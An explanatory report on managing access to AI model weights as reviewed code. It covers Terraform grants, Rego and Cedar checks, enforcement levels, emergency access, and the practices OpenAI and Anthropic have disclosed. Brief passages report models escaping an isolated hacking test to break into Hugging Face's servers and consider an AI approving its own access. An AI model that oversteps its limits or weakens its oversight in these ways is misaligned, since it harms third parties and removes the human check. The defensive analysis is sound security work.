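# Policy-as-code review of identity and access rules at AI developers

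## How access rules are written as code and put into effect

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of computer security that controls what people and programs may do with each resource. At a company that develops large AI models, the most sensitive resources are the model weights, which are the parameters learned in training and stored as files. RAND, a US research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and warned that an attacker who stole them could abuse the model almost without restraint.

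A developer can help protect model weights by gathering them on secured servers, whereas the research know-how behind them spreads through code, documents and conversations (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The security of the weights then depends heavily on the rules about who may read them on those servers. An engineer who cannot read the weights but can edit these rules can give anyone access, including themselves.

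Concern about this kind of exposure grew in late 2026. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees of AI companies can access after an alleged recording attempt in the case. In December, people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Level 3 keeps out criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. The scale covers every route to the weights, including physical theft, so the rating does not directly measure either company's access rules.

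Many organisations write their access rules as text files and keep them under version control, which records every edit along with its author and date. An edit takes effect only after review. People call this "policy as code", a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Roles, grants and approval requirements

Google Cloud, which rents out computers and storage, uses vocabulary typical of the large cloud providers. A principal is a person, a group or a program. A role is a named set of permissions, such as permission to read the files in one storage area. A grant gives a principal a role on a resource. Administrators can grant a permission only through a role that contains it.

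Resources sit inside containers, and a grant on a container applies to everything inside it. Someone with a reading role on a whole project can therefore read a storage area in it, even if no grant on the storage area itself names them. Other rules can remove access, such as a "deny policy", which blocks a permission regardless of the principal's roles. A principal's effective permission is the combined result of all these rules, and it may not appear in any single file or screen.

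An approval requirement means that someone else must consent before a principal can receive or use a role. OpenAI wrote in its June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* that staff request roles through an internal service called AccessManager, and that a request needs approval from several people if the role's policy requires it.

### Access files, check files and review rules

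Google Cloud calls the list of grants attached to a resource an "allow policy". In *Defining OPA Policies*, HashiCorp, which makes the deployment tool Terraform, uses "policy" to mean a rule that its service enforces on a proposed deployment, for instance that production systems must go to the correct region. "Policy as code" can thus refer to access rules written as files or to rules for checking changes to those files, and a company can have either without the other.

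A company that uses both access files and check files has three layers of rules. Access files declare roles, grants and approval requirements. Check files contain the rules a program uses to pass or block a proposed change. Review rules determine who must approve a change and who may skip that step. Access files and check files can be kept in the same kind of repository, where version control stores files and their history. HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* describes a direct connection, available to paying customers, between a repository and the set of checks in force. Review rules are usually kept in the repository's own settings.

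A weakness in one layer can make the others ineffective. An engineer who can loosen a check file can get a bad grant past the automated check, and an administrator who can edit the review rules can merge a grant file or a check file without anyone else reviewing it.

### One grant, from edit to live permission

Suppose a developer keeps its production weights in a Google Cloud storage area, or "bucket", named `weights-prod`. A group called `evals`, with 12 direct members, tests models before release and wants to read the weights. An engineer opens the access file and adds one line, which the plus sign marks here:

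```diff
 resource "google_storage_bucket_iam_member" "weights_readers" {
   for_each = toset([
     "group:training@example.com",
+    "group:evals@example.com",
   ])
   bucket = "weights-prod"
   role   = "roles/storage.objectViewer"
   member = each.value
 }
```

The first line opens a Terraform block that grants access to a bucket, and labels the block `weights_readers`. `for_each` repeats the block for every entry in the list, so two groups produce two grants. Each entry names a principal in the format that Google Cloud's *gcloud storage buckets add-iam-policy-binding* specifies, which is the kind of principal, a colon, and an address. `bucket` names the storage area, `role` names a predefined Google role for listing and reading stored files, and `member` is the current entry in the list.

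The block type determines what happens to existing grants. Pulumi's *BucketIAMMember* (2026), a reference page for a rival tool with matching resources, describes three types. One replaces every grant on the bucket, one sets the complete list of holders for a single role, and the one used here adds a holder without changing other grants. If somebody has already given a colleague access to `weights-prod` by hand, the colleague will keep that access and will not appear in this access file.

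The engineer saves the edit on a branch, a working copy of the files, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the edit into the shared version. Colleagues see the edit as a line-by-line difference like the one above, and the live system has not changed yet.

A build server now runs `terraform plan`. Terraform compares the access files with its own record of what it manages (the "state file") and with the live system, and lists what it would have to change. For this edit the list, slightly shortened, would be:

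```
google_storage_bucket_iam_member.weights_readers["group:evals@example.com"]
  will be created
  + bucket = "weights-prod"
  + member = "group:evals@example.com"
  + role   = "roles/storage.objectViewer"

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* advises teams to read this output beside the edited text to judge whether the change does what its author meant. Here the two match closely, but if forty buckets shared the same list of readers, a one-line edit would produce forty entries in the plan. Neither the text nor the plan shows the names of the twelve people in `evals`.

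The server then exports the plan as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and passes it to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules and returns a decision. The sample rule in *Terraform*, a tutorial for the widely used engine Open Policy Agent, assigns points to each planned creation, deletion or modification. It approves a plan automatically if the total is below 30 and nothing in the plan touches IAM. This approach suits `weights-prod`, but the sample code lists only resource types from Amazon's cloud, so a plan with one Google grant would score zero, touch no listed access resource, and pass. If the developer has added Google's types to its own version, the engine withholds automatic approval and the pull request waits for a person to review it.

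The review rules determine who must review the change. In this example, they require one engineer from the team that owns the weights, other than the author. This reviewer can quickly see that the line is correct Terraform. It is harder to judge whether the twelve evaluators need the production weights or could use a less sensitive copy, and neither the diff nor the plan helps answer that question. The grant also has no end date. Google Cloud supports time-based conditions on grants, so a careful reviewer might ask for one.

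After approval, the engineer merges the pull request, which adds the new line to the version that the company deploys. Terraform then computes a new plan. HashiCorp warns that this plan can differ from the one the reviewer saw, for instance because another pull request was merged first or someone changed the live system by hand. HashiCorp therefore advises teams to review the final plan as well.

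The deployment system, not the engineer, runs `terraform apply`, using a pipeline identity, a non-human account that can set permissions on `weights-prod`. This is partly for safety, since each engineer would otherwise need powerful keys on a laptop. HashiCorp cites that burden and risk as a common reason for moving Terraform to a shared server. But the arrangement also concentrates power, because anyone who can get the pipeline to run code of their choosing can make any grant that the pipeline identity can. The grant exists once `apply` finishes, though Google Cloud cautions that a change may take some time to affect its access checks. After that, the members of `evals` can read the weights.

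In the last step, Google Cloud logs the change to the bucket's permissions. Customers cannot turn this logging off, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. The event is named `storage.setIamPermissions`, and Tenable's *2.10 Ensure That the Log Metric Filter and Alerts Exist*, an item from a security checklist, recommends setting an alert for it. The entry would list the pipeline identity, because that account made the call, so an investigator would have to check the pull request to find out who wrote and approved the change. Google Cloud logs reads of stored data only if the customer turns that logging on. Under the default settings, the developer would therefore have a record that `evals` gained access to the weights, but no record of which member then copied them.

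These steps apply when a change is made through a pull request. Anyone with the right to set permissions on the bucket can bypass that process and make the same grant with a single command, which is shown in Google Cloud's *Set and manage IAM policies on buckets*.

### What Terraform, Open Policy Agent and Cedar each do

Terraform compares its configuration files with the live system, then uses each service's programming interface to make the system match the files. By itself, it does not check whether a change is wise.

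Open Policy Agent takes structured data of any kind as JSON, applies rules written in a language called Rego, and returns an answer. The input can be a Terraform plan. env0's *Open Policy Agent*, a guide from a vendor of deployment software, also lists API requests and changes to Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The answer has no effect until another program acts on it, so if the deployment system doesn't enforce a denial, the access is still granted.

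Cedar, a policy language with its own engine, decides individual access requests. Each time somebody attempts an action, the application asks Cedar whether this principal may take this action on this resource in this context, and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". A Cedar rule for the running example, in the form that Cedar uses for its own samples, might read:

```
permit (
    principal in Group::"evals",
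    action == Action::"read",
    resource == Bucket::"weights-prod"
);
```

The Cedar rule has almost the same content as the Terraform line but works differently. Google's storage service does not use Cedar, so the rule would matter only in software that the developer built itself, such as an internal service that hands out copies of weights. That software must send the relevant group memberships with each request, and if the membership list is wrong, the decision will be wrong even though the rule is correct. In a repository, such a rule counts as an access file. Changing it can alter decisions at once, with no Terraform plan to read beforehand.

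Because of these differences, the tools do not replace one another, although Open Policy Agent can also answer access requests, as Cedar does. Cedar takes a request with a principal, an action and a resource, and a plan that lists forty changes to a cloud account does not fit that format. Neither engine can create the grant on `weights-prod`. Terraform can, and it will create an unsafe grant unless a check or a person stops it.

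### Access to AI services as Terraform code

AI developers have begun to let their customers manage access as code. On July 28, 2026, OpenAI released guides to managing a customer organisation's resources with Terraform, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). The guides use an official plug-in, described in OpenAI's *Terraform provider*, that lets Terraform manage a customer's projects, users, groups, roles and service accounts (accounts that programs use).

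In the worked example in OpenAI's *Manage projects and access with Terraform*, the customer declares a project, a role with a single permission, a group, one member of that group, and an assignment that gives the group the role within the project. OpenAI points out that adding a role or a group gives nobody access until an assignment connects them. The assignment therefore grants the access, as the `evals` line does. The customer then saves the plan to a file, inspects it and applies that same file, so that the plan applied is the one just read. Terraform requires an administrator's key for this, and anyone who holds that key can change access without Terraform.

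A plan can lack information that a check needs. In this example's first plan, the assignment links a project, a role and a group that have no identifiers yet, because OpenAI's service generates identifiers only when Terraform creates each object. A check that searched the assignment for a particular group's identifier would find nothing, though it could still read the role's permissions elsewhere in the plan. Open Policy Agent warns its users about such gaps.

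The guide covers customers' access to OpenAI's services, not how OpenAI controls access to its own weights, about which little is public. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a press account of the 2024 post, reports that OpenAI required approval from several people for infrastructure changes and for access to unreleased weights. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, lists "policy systems" and "infrastructure-as-code" among the work of the team whose systems protect model weights. The new manager's tasks include replacing "broad standing privilege" with narrower access, which suggests that some such privilege remained when OpenAI wrote the advertisement. Both sources rely on OpenAI's own statements about its methods and aims, and neither establishes whether granting access to its weights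 begins with a change to a reviewed file or a request in AccessManager.

### Four questions that divide opinion

How far an AI developer should rely on reviewed access code is a matter of dispute, and the views divide on four questions.

- Which bad changes does review catch? A line that named `allUsers`, Google Cloud's term for anyone on the internet, would stand out in a pull request. The `evals` line looks the same whether the group has 12 members or 1,200.
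- Who may change the rules of review? The approval in the example is worth little if the author of the change can also edit the settings that require it.
- What changes access without passing review? A direct command to the storage service is one such route, and a new member of `evals` gains access to the weights although nobody has edited the access file.
- May AI systems write or approve access changes? OpenAI wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 was already suggesting roles to AccessManager's users, with people confirming the choice. An AI system that could approve its own access would remove the second person on whom the whole procedure depends.

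## The case for one reviewed route to every access change

The strictest position is that no access rule should take effect unless one person has proposed it as code and another has approved it. In the running example, only the pipeline identity could then set permissions on `weights-prod`, and administrators would have to edit the access file like everyone else to change them. Several arguments of varying strength support this position.

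### Stopping a bad change before it takes effect

When an administrator grants access in a cloud provider's web console, nobody else sees the change beforehand. Colleagues can notice it only from the log, and by then the person given access can already read the files. A pull request lets a colleague see the same change before it takes effect.

Access changes need review before they take effect because nobody can take back a copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a safety assessment of its Claude models, describes model weights as multi-terabyte files. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and 27 minutes at ten. A security team that learns of a bad grant from an alert has to understand and revoke it within that time. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which gives defenders longer to react, but they don't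 need to react if a reviewer has already rejected the grant.

Requiring a second approver also prevents an attacker from changing access rules with just one stolen account. Suppose fifty engineers can change access rules, and attackers have a 2% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others. If attackers need only one account, their chance of getting it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If they need two, one to propose the change and one to approve it, the chance falls to about 26%. If the approver must be one of five designated owners, it falls to about 6%.

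These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the protection by assuming that accounts are compromised independently, when one phishing campaign can capture several at once. It also assumes that an honest approver always rejects the attacker's change, but an approver might accept a line like the one for `evals` because it looks routine. Still, the calculation shows that much of the protection comes from limiting who may approve. The same applies to a dishonest employee, who has to deceive or recruit one of the owners.

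The arguments above also support reviewing most changes and leaving some to administrators. The reason to review every change is that changes made outside the pipeline then stand out in the logs. If only the pipeline identity ever sets permissions, a log entry that lists any other account means an attack, a mistake or an emergency, and the security team can investigate each one. If administrators also make ten legitimate changes a week by hand, an attacker's change is hard to tell apart from theirs. Checking the logs this way doesn't catch a bad change that goes through the pipeline, so it complements careful review but can't replace it.

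### Tracing and undoing a change

The cloud log lists only the pipeline identity, so an investigator depends on the repository for the names of the people involved. Those names can be unreliable because Git, the most widely used version control system, lets anyone type any name into the author field of a commit, which is a saved set of edits. A cryptographic signature fixes this by tying the commit to a key that only its author should hold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the stricter safeguards introduced with the company's Claude Opus 4 model, includes mandatory signatures among its measures. A commit's signature covers only authorship. The service that hosts the repository records who approved the pull request and any discussion of why `evals` needed the weights.

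Version control also makes a change easy to undo. An engineer reverts the commit, the Terraform plan shows one grant to be destroyed, and the pipeline removes it. Nobody has to remember the previous permissions, which helps most when one faulty edit has changed forty buckets. Reverting the commit does not recover any files that somebody copied while the grant was active.

The last argument is that a pipeline that regularly reapplies the access files can undo changes people make by hand in spite of the rule. Whether it does depends on how the engineers wrote the files. Reapplying the Terraform block from the running example would leave a hand-made grant in place. To remove the grant, the developer would need the resource type that sets the complete list of holders for a role, and even that would miss a grant under another role.

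Re-applying the configuration is good at removing forgotten grants, but its timing also makes it much less useful against a thief. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its deployment system enforced the expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, usually several times a day. With four evenly spaced runs a day, access granted by hand would last three hours on average and six at most, long enough to copy two terabytes over a fast connection. Because these runs follow changes, they may also be rarer at night and on weekends, when fewer engineers are at work.

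### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In a June 2024 post about its research supercomputers, OpenAI described most elements of this approach. The company used "infrastructure as code", in which engineers describe servers, networks and their settings in files and software sets them up. More than one party had to approve a change before it could be merged into the deployment branch, the version of the files that the pipeline deploys. The pipelines had access to secrets such as passwords and keys, so OpenAI restricted who could create, open or start them. It also restricted access to the machines that ran them. The strict position depends on such restrictions because the pipeline identity is powerful.

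OpenAI did not say whether its roles and grants were in those files. The post mentions role-based rules in Kubernetes, the system that runs the research workloads, and approval policies in AccessManager, the internal service for access requests. OpenAI did not explain where it kept either set of rules or how staff changed them. It also did not give the number of approvers, or say whether the author of a change counted as one of the parties or whether anyone could skip approval. OpenAI called the description a snapshot that would change over time, so it is evidence about 2024.

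The company's later statements are less specific about how changes reach its systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists encryption, approval by several parties and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI also says it regularly reviews the controls on who can access model parameters through software interfaces. The document does not mention code review or infrastructure as code. It gives more detail about changes to the framework itself than about changes to access rules. Named officials may propose updates to the framework, a board committee oversees the important ones, and OpenAI publishes a list of changes with reasons within 30 days.

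In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they aren't using them. Fewer standing privileges would leave fewer accounts able to make changes by hand. OpenAI did not explain how staff now propose and approve changes to the remaining privileges.

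In May 2025, Anthropic described new rules for repositories "containing model weights and security infrastructure". Some changes needed additional reviews, every commit needed a signature, and designated teams owned the critical parts of the code. The company also reviewed the security of infrastructure changes. Its build system verified signatures under SLSA, a framework for protecting software between the source code and the finished program. This makes it harder to swap in different code after the review. Partners that run Anthropic's models needed equivalent controls, including code review by several people.

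"Security infrastructure" could well include access files, but Anthropic did not define the term. Its list of threats is weak evidence that access files were not included. The company distinguished six routes of attack and presented the new review rules as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software or build tools that the company relies on. Review of access rules would most directly address privilege escalation, in which somebody with limited access expands it, and the list has a separate entry for that. The same review could serve both purposes. The document therefore shows that Anthropic had tightened review of sensitive code, but not whether new read access to the weights had to appear in that code.

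In February 2026, Anthropic said that people reviewed code before it joined the company's shared codebases. The review covered part of its research code and, for code that directly serves to build models or run infrastructure, the "large majority" of whatever was nontrivial. This is the broadest of these statements about human review, but it still falls short of the strict position because it allows for some infrastructure code that nobody reviews. Limiting the claim to "nontrivial" code is also risky for access rules, because the edit that opened `weights-prod` to `evals` was one line long. The statement may be out of date, because the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed a newer edition that covers events up to July 15.

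Both accounts are self-reported, and neither includes results from an outside test of the review process. They do show that a company that trains frontier models can review most of its infrastructure code. It remains unknown whether either company has extended this review to roles and grants.

### Standards and legal requirements

The idea of controlled change long predates AI developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies follow voluntarily. Three of these controls come close to requiring one reviewed route for every access change.

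- CM-3, on configuration change control, has an organisation decide which types of change it will control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it with security in mind, and keeps a record of the decision.
- CM-5, on access restrictions for change, has the organisation define and enforce who is able to change the system at all. One enhancement, CM-5(5), limits the privileges to make changes in live systems and calls for periodic reassessment of who holds them.
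- CM-5(4), a further enhancement, requires dual authorisation, so that selected changes cannot happen unless two qualified people approve and carry them out.

A pull request with a required approver can implement CM-3, and a rule that only the pipeline identity may set permissions can implement CM-5. But the catalogue supports the strict position less than this suggests. Under CM-3, each organisation chooses which changes to control, so it can leave out access grants. Dual authorisation for changes, CM-5(4), is optional because NIST does not include it in any of its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The catalogue covers individual accounts and their access rights mainly under AC-2, which requires approval but does not tie it to change control. Anthropic stated in 2025 that its security program incorporated standards from SP 800-53, but did not list which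 controls it had adopted.

RAND defines its five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should withstand. The December reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic near Level 3, which is meant to withstand insiders as well as criminal groups. Requiring a second approver serves that goal, because an insider already has a valid account and passes the checks that stop an outsider. RAND also urged developers to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, and the same advice applies to people who can change the access rules.

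Two legal texts deal with internal access more directly, but neither requires reviewed code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The company chooses its own methods. It may also withhold details to protect its security, which helps explain why public accounts give so little detail.

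The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more detailed. Signatories agree to authorise interface access to model parameters only for the people and software that need it, to enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and to audit the authorisations at least every six months. They may use other measures that achieve the same aims. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both the Californian law and the European code, and it promises "regular review" without stating an interval.

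An audit every six months and a review before each change catch different problems. An audit can find a grant that was reasonable in March but has had no purpose since June, which no reviewer in March could have caught. But a harmful grant can stay in place for months before an audit finds it. A developer could satisfy the code's wording on authorisation with audits and a well-run request system, without ever putting grants in a repository.

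More specific standards may follow. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute set out plans to develop technical practices with AI companies that could later inform formal standards. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

### Research speed and emergencies

Critics of the strict position say it is too slow. Researchers often need new combinations of data, models and machines, and a change that takes a minute to write may wait hours for an approver. If an outage or attack happens at night, every approver may be asleep.

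OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research can require rapid changes to infrastructure, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". A compensating control is a different protection that makes up for the missing one, such as an early expiry date or closer logging. A year later, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better measurement of whether staff resolve exceptions on time. That aim covers its whole security program, not only code review. Neither company said how many exceptions it has or how long they last.

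Defenders of a single route can accept exceptions, because an exception can itself be an entry in a reviewed file, with an owner, a reason and an end date. A team then waits for approval once and works freely within the exception until it expires. Exceptions become dangerous when nobody counts them, because each one that outlives its purpose is another way around review.

There is little evidence on how much reviewing every access change slows work. Anthropic reported that its stricter change management did not significantly reduce engineering speed, partly because Claude helped review routine changes, but it published no measurements. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that tight security in general can slow work more. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI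 models and datasets. It responded with strict controls on infrastructure configuration "at the cost of research velocity". In August, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work, with many workloads still paused.

Most of the work OpenAI described in August consisted of isolating workloads and moving them to safer environments, so the delays are little evidence of how long an engineer waits for a colleague to approve a pull request. They do show that a developer will slow its research when it considers the danger serious enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. A company that accepts a written justification as a condition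 for its largest experiments has less reason to reject one as a condition for granting access to model weights.

Emergencies need a separate answer because exceptions written in advance can't cover all of them. The usual solution is break-glass access. A developer keeps a few accounts that can set permissions directly, stores their credentials under seal, and has any use of them alert the security team immediately. NIST's catalogue includes an optional control for audited overrides of access rules, AC-3(10), and its guidance on dual authorisation exempts cases where an immediate response is needed to protect public or environmental safety.

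Re-applying the access file can revoke break-glass access while it is still needed. Suppose the file sets the complete list of who has access to `weights-prod`, and an engineer on night duty uses an emergency account to give herself access. If a colleague merges an unrelated change an hour later, the pipeline removes her access during the emergency because the file does not list it.

The opposite case is worse, because if she uses the account to cut off a group that contains an intruder, the next pipeline run will restore the intruder's access from the file, which still lists that group. A developer therefore has to pause the pipeline for the affected resources during an emergency, or let one person merge an urgent removal and a second person review it afterwards. Relaxing the rule for removals is safer than for additions, because a mistaken removal interrupts work but exposes nothing. However,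 an attacker could use the relaxed rule to lock out the defenders.

After the emergency, the engineer opens a pull request that either declares the change or lets the pipeline undo it. The second person then sees the change only after it has taken effect, which gives up the main advantage of review. If the emergency grant was a pretext, a reviewer can remove it the next morning but cannot recover weights that somebody copied overnight. When the change adds access, a developer can narrow this gap by requiring a second person on call to confirm the grant as it is made, and by setting it to expire after a few hours.

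## The case for automated checks over human judgment

Requiring a second person to approve every access change helps only if that person looks closely at each one. Supporters of automated checks argue that programs should decide most changes by applying written rules, leaving people to decide only those that the rules reject or do not cover. They say that a program applies the same rule every time and does not tire, and that a team can test it before relying on it.

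Some evidence suggests that human reviewers stop looking closely. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, usually asks users to approve each command that isn't on their list of allowed commands. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because people become less cautious when almost none of the commands they review are malicious.

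Malicious changes are rare both when people approve commands all day on their own machines and when they review a few grants on `weights-prod` each week, though the two jobs are different. If one access change in 2,000 is malicious, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.95% of the time and may go years without learning that anything is wrong.

A program checks the two-thousandth change exactly as it checked the first, and the last entry in a plan that covers forty storage buckets as thoroughly as the first. A team can also measure how well a rule works before adopting it, by running it on made-up plans with known answers and on every plan from the past year. Testing human reviewers the same way would mean planting bad changes in their queue.

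### A Rego rule for weights storage

Open Policy Agent reads the JSON version of a Terraform plan, which the build server produces with `terraform show -json`. The most important part for access is the `resource_changes` list. Each entry gives a resource's type, the planned actions, and the values it will have afterwards. Unchanged resources can also appear, with the action "no-op".

Suppose the developer puts the label `contents = "weights"` on every bucket that holds weights, and declares each bucket in the same Terraform configuration as its grants. This Rego rule blocks a new grant on such a bucket unless the group is on an approved list:

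```rego
package terraform.weights

approved := {"group:training@example.com"}

weights_buckets contains name if {
    some b in input.resource_changes
    b.type == "google_storage_bucket"
    b.change.after.labels.contents == "weights"
    name := b.change.after.name
}

deny contains msg if {
    some g in input.resource_changes
    g.type == "google_storage_bucket_iam_member"
    "create" in g.change.actions
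    g.change.after.bucket in weights_buckets
    not g.change.after.member in approved
    msg := sprintf("%v is not approved for %v",
                   [g.change.after.member, g.change.after.bucket])
}
```

The `weights_buckets` block collects the names of all labelled buckets. The `deny` block then checks each planned change. If a change meets every condition in the block, the engine adds a message to the `deny` set.

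The pull request that adds `evals` produces this input, shortened to the fields that the rule uses:

```json
{"resource_changes": [
  {"type": "google_storage_bucket",
   "change": {"actions": ["no-op"],
              "after": {"name": "weights-prod",
                        "labels": {"contents": "weights"}}}},
  {"type": "google_storage_bucket_iam_member",
   "change": {"actions": ["create"],
              "after": {"bucket": "weights-prod",
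                        "member": "group:evals@example.com"}}}
]}
```

The new grant meets all the conditions, so the result for `deny` is:

```json
["group:evals@example.com is not approved for weights-prod"]
```

If the member in the input is `group:training@example.com` instead, the condition `not g.change.after.member in approved` fails and the result is an empty list, `[]`.

According to HashiCorp, its hosted service, HCP Terraform, treats an empty list as a pass and anything else as a failure. A developer with its own build server can have the server mark the pull request as failed, which blocks the merge if the repository requires that check. The server should run the rule again on the plan Terraform computes after the merge.

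To give `evals` access, someone must now add the group to both the approved list and the access file. When people edit the list, they still judge whether the evaluators need the weights, and the program applies their decision to every later grant.

### How Cedar decides a request

Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying access. The word `deny` in the rule above has an effect only because the deployment system checks for it. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue that this freedom can make rules hard for later readers to understand. Most of them worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which designed the Cedar language with a fixed decision procedure.

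When a request arrives, Cedar's engine finds every policy whose conditions the request meets. It allows the request if these include at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policies, and denies it otherwise. Cedar therefore denies a request that matches no policy, and a single matching `forbid` policy overrides any number of matching `permit` policies.

The following policies would suit an internal service that hands out copies of the weights. The attribute `vetted` records whether an employee has passed a background check.

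```
permit (principal in Group::"evals", action == Action::"read", resource == Bucket::"weights-prod");
forbid (principal, action, resource == Bucket::"weights-prod")
  unless { principal.vetted };
```

Ana and Ben both belong to `evals` and ask to read the weights. Ana's record has `vetted` set to true, so the `permit` policy applies, the `forbid` policy does not, and Cedar allows her request. Ben's record has `vetted` set to false, so both policies apply and Cedar denies his request. If a colleague later adds a broad `permit` for all staff by mistake, Ben still cannot read the weights.

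This protection fails if Ben's record has no `vetted` attribute, because Cedar then cannot evaluate the `forbid` policy. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error. Only the `permit` policy then applies, so Ben can read the weights.

Cedar's validator is designed to catch such errors before a policy takes effect. It compares each policy with a schema, a file that declares the kinds of users, resources and actions that exist and their attributes. If the schema declares `vetted` as optional, the validator rejects the `forbid` policy until its author writes `principal has vetted && principal.vetted`, which treats a missing record as a failed check. If the schema declares the attribute as required, the validator accepts the original policy, and its safety then depends on the service supplying complete records. Validation is optional in Cedar, so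 a developer that relies on it should make it a required check on every pull request. Cedar also reports which policies caused errors during a decision, and the service can log these reports.

Cutler and colleagues on the AWS team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved among other things that access is denied by default and that `forbid` always overrides `permit`. Writing the proofs exposed several bugs in the design. Testing the model and the working software on random inputs found nearly two dozen more bugs. The Lean model is in Cedar's public repositories, so outsiders can examine it. The proofs cover the engine and the validator but not the policies a company writes, so Cedar will still apply a `permit` that names the wrong group.

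The researchers also compared Cedar's speed with that of Rego and OpenFGA, another open-source authorisation system. They rebuilt the access rules of three applications in each language: a document store modelled on Google Drive, a code host modelled on GitHub, and a to-do list. For each application and data size, they timed 100,000 random requests with all data in memory. At the median, Cedar was 28.7 to 35.2 times faster than OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego, depending on the application. In the document store, as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each grew from 5 to 50, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676.

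AWS employees ran this comparison of their own product, and Rego was slower partly because it had to work out nested group memberships again for each request. The researchers acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application computes those memberships beforehand. The difference would matter little for access to weights, because even 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second, and copying the files takes minutes or hours. Cedar's analysis tools are more relevant to reviewers. They can prove whether an edited set of policies allows exactly the same requests as the old one, which took 75.1 milliseconds on average in the paper's examples.

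Cedar is a younger project than Open Policy Agent. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software, accepted Cedar at its entry level, Sandbox, in October 2025, according to CNCF's *Cedar*. AWS wants to take it through Incubation to Graduated, the top level, which Open Policy Agent has already reached. InfoQ's *Cedar Joins CNCF Sandbox* (2026) lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's adopters.

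### What happens when a check fails

A rule can be correct and still have no effect, because its consequence is a separate setting. HashiCorp's services accept rules in three languages: Rego, HashiCorp's own Sentinel, and a newer one named Terraform policy. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* gives these enforcement levels:

| Language | Reports the failure only | Stops the run, but permitted users can override | Stops the run until someone fixes the cause |
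|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory |
| Open Policy Agent (Rego) | Advisory | Mandatory | No such level |
| Terraform policy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |

So "mandatory" means different things in neighbouring rows. If a developer uploads the weights rule in Rego and marks it mandatory, anyone with permission to manage overrides can still apply the plan that gives `evals` access.

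HCP Terraform has an option, set for a whole group of policies, that lets permitted users override every failure in the group, including failures of hard mandatory policies, Sentinel's strictest level. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, however, states that the only way around a hard mandatory policy is to remove it. Several customers asked HashiCorp's support staff why the override was possible, and andrewassaf7 (2025) proposed a note in the documentation to explain it. Administrators can also exclude particular workspaces (separately managed sets of infrastructure) from a group of policies, according to HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in Terraform Enterprise*. An auditor therefore has to read these settings as well as the rule to know whether a check is enforced.

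Sentinel rules are advisory by default, which lets a team run a new rule for a month without blocking anyone and count how often it would have stopped a legitimate change. The danger is that the rule stays advisory after the trial. In *OPA checks*, a set of rules from the Canadian Digital Service, a cloud access policy that lacks a condition limiting it to the organisation's own account produces only a warning, while an outdated version of a programming language blocks the change. Warnings suit rules with many legitimate exceptions, but a person has to notice them, so an inattentive reviewer can still miss the problem.

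### Automated approval in practice

The UK's Ministry of Justice is building a service that approves some infrastructure changes without a human reviewer. When someone opens a pull request in the repository for its Cloud Platform, which hosts the ministry's digital services, Open Policy Agent checks the Terraform plan and the service posts the results as a comment. If the pull request fails, engineers take it to the platform team, as they did before. The ministry's *OPA Auto Approve*, last reviewed in August 2025, describes the service as a work in progress that the ministry hopes will reduce review time. The ministry does not report how many changes the service approves or how often it is wrong.

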